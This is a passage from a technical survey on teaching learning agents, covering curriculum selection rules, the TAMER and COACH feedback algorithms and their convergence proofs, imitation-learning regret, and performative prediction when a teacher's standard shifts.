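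The teacher shows the demonstration with the highest ratio of learner difficulty to teacher difficulty, Ψ<sup>L</sup>(ξ) / Ψ<sup>E</sup>(ξ), where L marks the learner's current policy and E the teacher's. The table gives a driving example with invented numbers.

| Demonstration | Chance that the learner does this | Chance that the teacher does this | Learner difficulty | Teacher difficulty | Ratio |
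|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty road | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Steering round a stone | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Taking an odd detour | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 50 | 2 |

Steering round the stone comes first because the teacher does it often and the learner hardly ever does. The detour comes later, even though it is the hardest for the learner, because the teacher would rarely take it either.

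Yengera and colleagues prove that their teaching rule reaches the target exponentially fast when the learner infers a reward function from the demonstrations, provided that function is linear and each action has a predictable result. For a learner that copies the teacher's actions directly, they prove only that expected progress rises with learner difficulty and falls with teacher difficulty, and the proof relies on an approximation.

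The rule doesn't use the step size, but the results on expected progress assume the step size is small enough that the difficulty term in the earlier expansion is negligible beside the usefulness term. This assumption fails in the last row of the step-size table, where the difficulty term is larger.

In a simulated driving task, the rule consistently beat both random ordering and SCOT, an existing method that computes a small set of demonstrations before training begins. SCOT gave random demonstrations once its set ran out. The adaptive teacher could return to a skill when the learner got worse at it. This comparison supports adapting, although SCOT is designed to find the smallest set that identifies the right reward function, not to teach that function as quickly as possible.

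Yengera and colleagues also tested a teacher that could only estimate the learner's policy by probing it at intervals. It performed about as well as a teacher with full access. At some points, probing every 40 steps worked slightly better than probing at every step, possibly because the best next demonstration isn't always best in the long run.

### Choosing tasks that the learner sometimes solves

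For a learner that practises by trial and error, the teacher can choose tasks by their success rate. The rule of Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is to pick the task with the highest value of:

p(p\* − p)

Here p is the learner's current chance of success and p\* is the highest chance any policy could achieve. If p\* is 1, the score peaks at 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time.

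The proof covers tasks with one step and two actions, only one of which can succeed. Training on one task has no effect on the others. The learner gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it changes only when it succeeds, which happens with probability p. The size of the change depends on how unlikely it was to choose the right action, which is 1 − p/p\*. Expected progress is therefore:

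2ηp(1 − p/p\*)

Very hard tasks rarely produce a success, and very easy ones leave little to learn. This formula matches the rule when p\* is the same for every task, but the two can disagree otherwise. For example, the rule gives a task with p = 0.1 and p\* = 1 a score of 0.09, and a task with p = 0.2 and p\* = 0.4 a score of 0.04. It picks the first, although the formula predicts slightly more progress on the second. The researchers usually can't know p\*, so they set it to 1 in their experiments. They acknowledge that this could work badly if no policy can succeed more than half the time.

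The results below show the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, after a million training steps in two of the five simulated environments.

| How the program chose tasks | Steering an object through a gate | Rearranging a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal rule, success rates measured | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Proximal rule, success rates estimated by the learner | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| At random | 0.36 | 0.64 |
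| Favouring easy tasks | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Favouring hard tasks | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Measuring success rates raised the total to 17 million simulated steps in the first environment and 34 million in the second, for the same million steps of training. Using the learner's own estimate of its chances avoided the extra steps. In the second environment, the learner improved more slowly with random choice than with this estimate, but did nearly as well by the end.

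*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) shows why a learner can learn nothing from a hard task. In one of its proofs, the learner is rewarded only if it takes the correct branch at each of H forks. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)<sup>H</sup>, so with 20 forks it needs about a million attempts on average before it receives any reward to learn from.

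A moderate success rate can also mislead. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) separates true successes from correct answers reached by the wrong method. One of its tasks is to say whether a set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A model that looks at the wrong digits is still right half the time. The proximal rule would give this task its highest score, even though the model would be rewarded for using the wrong method.

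### What a human teacher can observe

The person steering the TurtleBot's training saw only its movements. The rules above need a good deal more.

| Rule | What the teacher needs | What a person can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule | The learner's parameters, the target parameters and the step size | The learner's answers, and how they change after a lesson |
| Demonstration ratio | The chance that the learner would act out each demonstration | What the learner does in a few situations |
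| Proximal rule | Current and best possible success rates on every task | Recent successes and failures on the tasks tried so far |

The proximal rule is the most realistic for a person to follow because it only requires judging the learner's ability. People in the study by Ho and colleagues judged a dog's ability more accurately than its rate of improvement. Estimating a step size requires judging improvement, because the teacher has to work out how far a single lesson moved the learner. The theory suggests that mistakes in this estimate can do the most damage.

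Even the proximal rule requires more testing than a person could do. One of the collections used by Tzannetos and colleagues contained 24,000 tasks. The driving simulation had 800 possible states, and the teacher that probed the learner tested it in all of them. A person might manage a dozen tests and would have to guess the other results from what they believe about the learner. If the learner updates only at the end of a session, people also see the effects of several lessons at once.

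A teacher's knowledge of the learner can also go out of date. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) studies what happens when a learner learns something while its teacher is absent, for example from a second teacher. The learner infers what the absent teacher doesn't know and tells them. With these statements, the learner ended up closer to the intended goal than with no information or with an alternative kind of statement. Participants' teaching was also better than with no information, but not better than with the alternative statements.

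All these rules also assume a fixed target, whether w\*, the teacher's policy or a definition of success. The practitioners who changed their criteria while grading tweets had no fixed target. Such a teacher could know the learner's parameters and step size exactly and still choose examples that lead the learner to a standard the teacher will soon abandon.

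## Convergence proofs when feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour

Policy-dependent feedback changes as the learner improves, so whether training converges depends on how the learner interprets that feedback. TAMER, the algorithm behind the Tetris experiments, predicts feedback only from the situation and the action. COACH assumes that feedback also depends on the learner's current policy.

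### TAMER: predicting the teacher's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat learning from a teacher as a prediction problem. The learner keeps an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), of the feedback the teacher will give for action a in state s. When the teacher gives feedback h, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

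Here α is the step size. In practice the learner updates a model's weights, so feedback in one state also changes the model's predictions for similar states.

The learner then takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't add up the feedback it expects later, because Knox and Stone assume that teachers have already allowed for an action's long-term effects. The learner therefore has no incentive to collect praise in a loop. It also usually doesn't need to explore at random. If the teacher keeps punishing an unwanted action, that action's estimate eventually falls below that of another action, which the learner then tries.

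Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 rows per game on average. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. Stopping did not harm the agents' performance, because TAMER makes no update without feedback.

Knox and Stone already suspected that feedback was a "moving target" because trainers expected better behaviour for the same praise as the agent improved. They had not tested this, but they recommended prediction methods that can follow a changing target. They also pointed out that the predictions needn't be accurate, as long as they rank the actions in each state correctly.

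### COACH: the teacher as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues start from policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that most increases the expected discounted reward, ρ. An established theorem gives this direction:

∇ρ = Σ<sub>s</sub> d<sup>π</sup>(s) Σ<sub>a</sub> ∇π(a|s) Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to θ, and d<sup>π</sup>(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, with less weight on later visits. The learner can't calculate the whole sum, but it can estimate it by acting. After each action it makes the update:

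Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the learner taking some actions more often than others. The number f must be an estimate of Q. In an actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second learned component, the critic, supplies f.

The update is still correct on average if f has an expected value of Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) is any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so v(s) cancels:

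Σ<sub>a</sub> ∇π(a|s) v(s) = v(s) ∇Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a|s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

Setting v(s) to V<sup>π</sup>(s) turns f into the advantage, so a teacher whose feedback equals either Q or the advantage can replace the critic. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on this idea. With such a teacher, it converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change to the parameters would improve.

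### One situation and three actions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner in one situation can choose between three actions worth 0, 5 and 10.

| Stage | Probabilities of the three actions | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +9.5 |
| Late | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 9.5 | −9.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

A learner that takes one label for the middle action from each stage and averages them gets 0. This average doesn't show that the action was worth adopting early on and dropping later.

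Labels from the same stage always rank the actions correctly, because the teacher subtracts the same V from each. Mixing labels from different stages can reverse the ranking. The learner never tries the best action early in training, so it may end up with only early labels of +4.5 for the middle action and only late labels of +0.5 for the best one. If it compares averages, it will prefer the middle action. After ten early labels for that action, it would need nine late ones to bring the average below 0.5.

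COACH applies each label to the policy that the teacher was judging. Suppose the learner keeps a preference score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The average change in an action's score is then proportional to its probability times its advantage. For the middle action, this product is 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 early on and −0.45 later, so the learner first adopts the action and then drops it. The best action's score doesn't change in the early stage because the learner never tries it. This is one reason a learner can converge without finding the best policy.

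The advantage of the best action shrinks from 9.5 to 0.5 as the learner adopts it, and reaches 0 when the learner always chooses it. This matches observers' reports that praise fades. Once the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, and the teacher needs to respond only to mistakes.

### How smaller rewards made a robot unlearn

Fading praise is a problem for TAMER. In the TurtleBot scenario from the first section, the robot stopped staying still after its trainer rewarded it for doing so. Suppose its reward estimates were 8 for staying and 5 for moving forward, with a step size of 0.5. A single reward of 1 would lower the estimate for staying to 8 + 0.5(1 − 8) = 4.5, so the robot would move forward.

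TAMER compares each reward with its prediction, so a reward that is smaller than expected acts as a punishment. COACH compares each reward with zero, so any praise makes the action more likely. Because TAMER makes no update when the teacher is silent, a trainer who praises generously and then stops altogether does no harm. Tapering the praise gradually does cause harm, and a teacher who signals the advantage would taper it in this way.

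The same study compared the two algorithms on five behaviours, and COACH learned all of them. TAMER learned the three simple ones but tended to forget earlier lessons, so the trainer had to repeat them. TAMER failed at both behaviours that the trainer built up from parts. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. After the trainer taught it about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

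The other failure had a different cause. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach. COACH can credit a reward to a long series of earlier actions by using an eligibility trace, a running record of recent choices. The trace for +4 would have taken almost four minutes to halve, longer than any training session. TAMER spread its credit over a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

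The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, and the study reports no success rates. It is good evidence of how TAMER can fail, but it doesn't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

### Three kinds of simulated teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid, where the learner had to walk round a row of forbidden squares to reach a goal. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

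| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the goal, penalty for forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Fixed rating of each action | Poor, because of positive reward cycles | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage under the current policy | Mostly poor, with 14% of runs still doing badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never reached the goal | Best |

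Each algorithm performed best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH performed better than the others with feedback it wasn't designed for. The simulated teacher calculated the advantage exactly from the learner's policy, which no person could do.

The comparison may also be weak evidence about TAMER's unlearning. The paper's update rule for the simulated version adds a fraction of each signal to a running total. If the simulation used that rule as written, smaller praise could not have lowered a total, so the failures must have had another cause.

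### Discounted rewards and E-COACH

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues describe a gap they found in the original COACH algorithm. In the policy gradient, the discount factor, γ, reduces the value of later rewards and also gives less weight to states that the learner reaches later. COACH has no discount factor, only λ, the rate at which its eligibility trace fades. λ can reduce the value of later rewards, but it can't give less weight to later states.

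Their example is a choice between two paths. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH acts as if γ were 1, so it always goes left. At γ = 0.5, it settles on a path worth 9 when the other is worth 10.

This example depends on a trace that doesn't fade. If λ equalled γ, COACH would discount the later 10 correctly and go right, but it would still give too much weight to states it reaches late. The excess weight matters when states share policy parameters, as they did on the TurtleBot, because improving the policy in one state can then make it worse in another.

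Shah and colleagues propose a variant called E-COACH, for "episodic COACH". It multiplies the update at step t of each episode by γ<sup>t</sup>. Its trace resets at the start of each episode and doesn't fade within it. This matches the mathematical objective, but it would work badly for a human teacher in a long episode. At the TurtleBot's pace of about 30 decisions a second, with γ = 0.99, feedback given after 20 seconds would count for about 0.2% as much as feedback at the start.

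### What the E-COACH theorems prove

The theorems cover three kinds of teacher.

With reward feedback, the teacher reports the task's immediate reward for each action. E-COACH then makes the same update on average as REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm. It converges to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some change to the policy would still improve it.

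With advantage feedback, the trace credits earlier actions with the advantages of later ones. Under the current policy, those later advantages average to zero, so they add noise but no bias, and the average update again matches REINFORCE's. The paper's abstract lists advantage feedback among the cases where the original COACH can behave suboptimally, but the paper concludes in its analysis that COACH should converge in this case too.

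**Policy feedback.** The teacher has a target policy in mind and gives 1 if the action matches it and 0 otherwise. Shah and colleagues treat this as a substitute problem in which the 1s and 0s are the reward. They assume that E-COACH has already learned a nearly optimal policy for the substitute, then prove that this policy is also nearly optimal for the real task:

loss on the real task ≤ Wδ

Here δ is the remaining difference between the learned and target policies, summed over discounted visits to each state, and W is the largest magnitude a value can have. The paper defines W from the starting state alone, but the proof requires a bound that holds in every state. The result is also conditional, because the theorem for reward feedback guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point, and neither has to be nearly optimal.

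The proof for policy feedback also assumes that a learner following the target policy keeps earning 1 forever. Fido's owner used the same scheme, but Fido's session ended at the door, so he could earn more by pacing. E-COACH also adds up later feedback, so in a task that ends at the goal it could likewise learn to put off finishing. COACH avoided this problem in the grid simulation by crediting each signal only to the latest action.

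All of these derivations treat the policy as fixed during an episode, although E-COACH updates it after every step. The difference is small if the learning rate is small.

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH with simulated teachers in a 10-by-10 grid, where it learned from all three kinds of feedback. Q-learning also did well with advantage feedback, unlike in the earlier grid. They offer no proof that Q-learning converges with advantage feedback, because the policy and the feedback change each other and would have to converge together. They suggest that gradually lowering Q-learning's learning rate might achieve this.

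*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods whose reward signals change during training, and classifies COACH's guarantee as local convergence on COACH's own criterion. The guarantee does not extend to finding the best policy for a separately defined task reward.

### Teachers who misjudge the learner

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that people have to estimate the learner's policy from its actions, and a few actions reveal little. In the three-action illustration, a teacher who watches ten early choices has a 35% chance of never seeing the middle action. The estimate can also lag, because the learner keeps changing while the teacher watches. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have focused more on how agents learn from feedback than on whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy.

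Because v(s) cancels, COACH can tolerate a teacher whose estimate of V lags behind the learner. Suppose the learner has reached the late stage, but the teacher still believes that V is 0.5. The teacher praises the middle action with +4.5, although its true advantage is −4.5, and praises the best action with +9.5. The learner takes the best action nine times as often, so the gain for that action outweighs the gain for the middle one, and the average update is the same as with the correct advantages. Individual updates are noisier, so the learner needs more of them. By the same reasoning, the trainers who punished the virtual dog for a habitual step would do no lasting harm if they set the same high expectation for every action.

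This tolerance depends on the teacher being able to vary the size of the signals. If the teacher could send only +1 or −1 and believed that V was 9.5 in the early stage, they would punish the worst and middle actions equally, and the learner couldn't tell which was better. The TurtleBot's trainer could choose from three values, although rapid presses added up.

Errors also don't cancel when they affect some actions more than others. Suppose a robot has become good at getting through a doorway, but its teacher hasn't noticed. The teacher will undervalue the actions that lead towards the door and judge the rest correctly. In tasks with many steps, Q depends on what the learner will do later, so a teacher with an outdated view of the policy can rank actions wrongly.

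Random errors in ratings average out, and a teacher who skips actions at random only slows learning. Selective silence is more serious. If a teacher in the early stage responded to every middle action but only one in ten of the best actions, the average feedback would be 4.5 for the middle action and 0.95 for the best.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. Two of the researchers trained agents in Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals of +1 or −1.

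The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved and had almost stopped by the end of the patrol task. In the gold block task, most of their early feedback was negative, which is closer to what a teacher signalling the advantage would give than the praise that dominated in Sophie's Kitchen. However, these trainers knew the theory behind the algorithm, and Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-experts for later.

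The original COACH did poorly on both tasks. It sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it. To prevent this, Deep COACH keeps the probabilities of its actions close together, so that a few feedback signals can change which action is most likely. The theory requires the agent to choose actions at random according to these probabilities, but Deep COACH always takes the most likely one because random choices made the agent's behaviour hard for a trainer to judge.

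Deep COACH departs further from the theory by storing feedback and learning from it repeatedly. To compensate, it multiplies each stored action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. This correction doesn't fully solve the problem of outdated praise. In the three-action illustration, the middle action has a probability of 0.1 in both stages, so the ratio is 1 and the learner reuses the early +4.5 at full strength. Stored praise for the best action could outweigh it, but the early learner never took that action.

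In the patrol task, the agent sometimes cut across the room late in training after learning from stored feedback, though it nearly always recovered after a few more updates. Deep TAMER, a neural network version of TAMER, sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. It also needed many more feedback signals early on before its behaviour changed.

### Limiting the use of old feedback

More recent methods try to get more out of each signal without treating it as a permanent rating. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback that 50 people had given while watching agents learn three games for 5 or 10 minutes each. The method compares clips from the same five-second window rather than predicting the scores directly. Each window holds ten clips, which gives 45 comparisons, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as a tie. The method then learns a reward model from these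 comparisons and uses it to continue the training after the person has left.

The three-action table shows why this can help. The advantage of the middle action changes by 9 between the two stages, but the gap between the middle and best actions is 5 in both. A short window keeps V roughly constant for any one situation. But the clips in a window may show different situations, and then the difference between their advantages doesn't indicate which outcome was better.

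Ji and Chen found that their method beat direct prediction of scores when the feedback was good. A version that combined many people's judgements was more reliable, and in the more complex games it beat a reward designed by experts. They attribute the inconsistency in the raw scores to people's changing expectations, and support this with a plot in which similar clips received very different scores. Random noise would also produce such a plot, so the improvement doesn't confirm their explanation.

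Old corrections can mislead a learner even if they were right when given. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes this problem in D-COACH, which is a different algorithm from COACH despite its name. In D-COACH, a teacher indicates which way to change an action. Suppose the ideal steering angle is 10 degrees. The learner steers at 0, the teacher signals "more", and the learner records 5 as its target. Once it has learned to steer at 8, the stored target would pull it back toward 5. D-COACH therefore keeps only recent corrections, but this makes it overfit to recent experience and learn less efficiently.

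A learner can avoid this by storing the direction together with the action that prompted it. "More" remains the right direction for a steering angle of 0, however well the learner now steers. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the teacher's direction for any situation and action, then uses it to adjust the actions the learner proposes. To speed up learning, this method needed about a fifth as many labels as learning from good-or-bad ratings in a billiards game, and almost a tenth as many in a robot navigation task.

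Even so, the model became less reliable as its adjustments led to actions unlike those the teacher had judged, so Schiavi and colleagues collected feedback on the adjusted actions and retrained the model. All the comparisons used programs as teachers, and only the final navigation test used feedback from a person.

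## Convergence proofs when the teacher's standard moves

The proofs for COACH and E-COACH allow feedback to change with the learner's policy, but they assume the teacher's standard stays fixed. If the standard changes too, a proof must assume that it eventually settles, that it changes only by a limited amount, or that it responds only weakly to the learner.

### Static and dynamic regret

A person new to steering a robot by remote control will give clumsy corrections at first and better ones later. Researchers have studied this kind of teacher in on-policy imitation learning, where the learner acts and the teacher then labels each situation the learner encountered with the action it should have taken.

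Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, explain why the learner has to act for itself. A car trained only on recordings of people driving down the middle of a road will make small errors and drift towards the edge, and the recordings don't show how to get back. If the car drives during training, the teacher can label these situations too. DAgger, a widely used algorithm of this kind, fits the policy to all the labels collected so far, lets the learner act again, and repeats.

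Let f<sub>n</sub>(θ) be the loss in round n, meaning how far a policy with parameters θ is from the teacher's labels in the situations of that round. There are two ways to compare the learner's total loss with what was possible:

Static regret = Σ f<sub>n</sub>(θ<sub>n</sub>) − min<sub>θ</sub> Σ f<sub>n</sub>(θ)

Dynamic regret = Σ f<sub>n</sub>(θ<sub>n</sub>) − Σ min<sub>θ</sub> f<sub>n</sub>(θ)

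Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy across all rounds, while dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round. Suppose a teacher wants the answer 0 for 50 rounds and 10 for the next 50. A learner that always answers 5 has a squared error of 25 in every round, or 2,500 in total. No other fixed answer does better, so its static regret is 0. Its dynamic regret is 2,500, because a learner that followed the teacher would have made no error. For this reason, *ANACONDA* (2022), which studies learning from comparisons, rejects fixed benchmarks when preferences change.

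Even with a fixed teacher, low dynamic regret is harder to guarantee because each policy change also changes which situations the learner encounters. Lee and colleagues show in simulation that training can fail to converge for this reason. Their proofs assume that the situations change gradually as the policy changes.

### A teacher who converges

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, extend this analysis to a teacher whose labels change during training but eventually settle. They judge the learner by the final teacher's labels, although it has learned mostly from earlier ones. Their theorem is:

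regret against the final teacher ≤ ordinary regret + 4δ Σ gap<sub>i</sub>

The ordinary regret uses the labels the learner received. The gap in round i is the average distance between those labels and the ones the final teacher would have given in the same situations, and δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. The factor of 4 arises because the proof swaps the labels twice, once for the learner and once for the comparison policy, and each swap changes a squared error by at most 2δ times the distance between the old and new labels.

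What matters is how quickly the teacher settles. The table adds up three invented patterns over 10,000 rounds.

| Gap in round i | Sum of gaps | Average gap per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | about 10 | 0.001 |
| 1/√i | about 199 | 0.02 |
| Always 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

In the first two rows, the average error keeps falling as training goes on, so the teacher's early mistakes eventually add almost nothing to the error per round. Only the constant gap leaves a lasting average error. The bound is pessimistic for a teacher whose labels are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because it adds up the distances even when the errors would cancel.

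A learner that pools all its labels can still lag behind its teacher. In the second row, the teacher is 0.01 from the final standard by round 10,000. If all the errors were in the same direction, the average label would be about 0.02 from that standard.

The guarantee for static regret requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola and so has a single lowest point. The range of actions must also be limited, and the policy's actions must not change too abruptly with its parameters. For dynamic regret, the situations the learner encounters must also change gradually with the policy, and the loss must curve steeply enough to outweigh that change. If the learner takes gradient steps instead of solving for the best policy each round, the loss must also be smooth, meaning its slope never changes too suddenly. The loss is generally not strongly convex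 when the policy is a neural network, although the method worked with neural networks in the experiments.

The theorem requires the teacher to converge but not to improve, so a teacher who settles into a bad habit meets its conditions, and the learner will acquire the habit. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing good performance means also assuming that the labels improve.

The teacher in their experiments was a program that planned each action with a model of the robot's movements. It improved this model using data from the learner's attempts, so each side's progress depended on the other's. The learner closely matched its teacher on two simulated tasks and on a surgical robot, and chose actions 20 to 80 times faster. The paper gives a person getting used to a remote-control interface as an example of a converging teacher, but the experiments did not include one. A person's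 teaching may not converge at a comparable rate, or at all.

### A standard that follows the learner

A teacher's standard can also move because of what the learner does. Suppose a language model has one adjustable number, θ, for the formality of its answers, with 0 as neutral. Its teacher's ideal depends on what they are used to reading:

target = a + bθ

If b is positive, the teacher gets used to formal answers and wants even more formal ones. If b is negative, the teacher overcorrects, asking for casual answers when the current ones seem stiff. The table shows what happens when a is 10 and the learner starts at 0. In each round, the learner moves either all the way to the teacher's latest target (full retraining) or halfway there.

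| b | Full retraining | Moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5 … settles at 20 | 0, 5, 8.8, 11.6 … settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4 … runs away | 0, 5, 10.5, 16.6 … runs away |
| −2 | 0, 10, −10, 30 … oscillates outward | 0, 5, 2.5, 3.75 … settles at 3.33 |

Training can only settle where the target equals the learner's current value, which is at a/(1 − b). If the learner moves a fraction s of the way to the target each time, its distance from that point is multiplied by:

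1 − s(1 − b)

Training converges if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. When b is −2, full retraining gives a multiplier of −2, so every correction overshoots by more than the last. Moving halfway gives −0.5, and the overshoots shrink, so slow learning fixes overcorrection. When b is above 1, the multiplier is above 1 for every positive s, so slow learning can only delay runaway agreement.

In the first row, the teacher ends up fully satisfied at 20, although they wanted 10 when they first read neutral answers.

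### Stable and optimal models

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the general problem of models that change the data on which people later judge and retrain them. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, charges a higher interest rate, and thereby makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining on that data changes nothing.

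They prove that full retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < m/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model, m is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. For squared error, m and β are equal, so the formality example meets the condition when b lies between −1 and 1. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is dropped.

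The condition depends on the size of the teacher's response but not its direction, so the same limit applies to runaway agreement and overcorrection. The paper's theorem for gradual learning is even stricter. For a learner that moves halfway, it covers response sizes only up to about 0.29, although the formula above shows that this learner converges for any b between −3 and 1. The formula assumes a linear teacher, while the theorem has to hold for every kind of response within its limit.

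*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the requirement that the loss be convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks rarely satisfy, but it makes a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

A stable model does not always have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a grader. Suppose a model predicts how likely a grader is to approve a certain kind of answer, and the grader sees the prediction before deciding. In this example, with invented numbers, the grader would approve 70% of these answers without seeing a prediction. Each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises approval by 0.2 points.

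| | Prediction | Actual approval | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining leads to the stable model, whose prediction is accurate. The optimal model is overconfident but has a lower error because its influence makes the grader more predictable. "Optimal" here means having the lowest loss after counting the model's influence on people, which may not be what the teacher wants. When the loss is strongly convex, the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/m apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so they are close if the teacher responds only weakly.

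### Results that allow any response

Retraining may never converge if the teacher responds abruptly to the learner. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, the right answer is 1 when the learner's value is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No single value is stable, so full retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A grader who always finds the current answers either too short or too long behaves in much the same way.

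Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose at random among all the models it produced during training. They prove that this mixture becomes stable if the training algorithm has low static regret, no matter how the data respond to each model. Stable here means that no single model would have done better, on average, on the data the mixture produced.

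The proof separates sampling error from the algorithm's average regret. Each new piece of data may depend on the current model but is otherwise a fresh random sample, so sampling errors average out to zero. For gradient descent on a convex loss, average regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. The same argument works if the data depend on every earlier model, as they would with a grader who remembers old outputs.

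In the alternating example, a learner that fits all its past data, as DAgger does, outputs the average of its past targets and ends up close to the optimal value, 0.5. The same method also converges with the overcorrecting teacher, where b = −2. The first three targets are 10, −10 and 10, so the learner's values are 10, 0 and then 3.33, where it stays. But averaging is slow when the teacher's standard moves in the same direction as the learner. With b = 0.5, the learner has only reached 18.9 after 100 updates, whereas full retraining passes that value after five.

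Farina and Perdomo say their result explains why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. They mean that the learner ends up with no reason to switch to another model, which is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. The guarantees for gradient descent require the parameters to stay within fixed limits. Suppose formality can't exceed 100 and b is 1.2. The learner climbs to 100, where the teacher wants 130. No permitted value would please the teacher more, so the learner is stable, even though the feedback has pushed it to the limit. Farina and Perdomo also note that stable models can have the highest possible loss in the worst case, and ask what conditions would rule this out.

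### Rewards that respond to the policy

Performative reinforcement learning studies how a policy can change both the rewards and the transitions, which are the way actions lead to new situations. A person who only gives feedback changes the rewards. A person who adds or removes obstacles as the agent improves, like the users in the study by Zeng and colleagues, also changes the transitions.

Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the rewards and transitions respond gradually to the learner's policy and the learner uses enough regularisation, here a penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. The more strongly the teacher's rewards respond, the larger the penalty has to be, so the final policy reflects the penalty as well as the teacher's rewards.

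*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) applies mixtures to this setting. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would have earned more in the environments that the mixture produced. If only the rewards respond to the current policy, training can bring a mixture as close to global stability as desired, even if the teacher's response is abrupt. This case includes both policy-dependent feedback and a standard that moves with the learner.

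However, the theorem requires the learner to know the value of every action in every situation. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the learner needs about 7,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most a tenth of the highest possible total reward. Another algorithm in the paper estimates these values from samples, but it still has to try every action in every situation each round. A person training a robot by hand could not supply that much feedback.

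The guarantee weakens quickly if the transition probabilities also respond. At the same discount factor, the bound is always at least 900 times the size of the change in those probabilities. Since the highest possible total reward is 10, the bound is uninformative once that change exceeds about 0.011.

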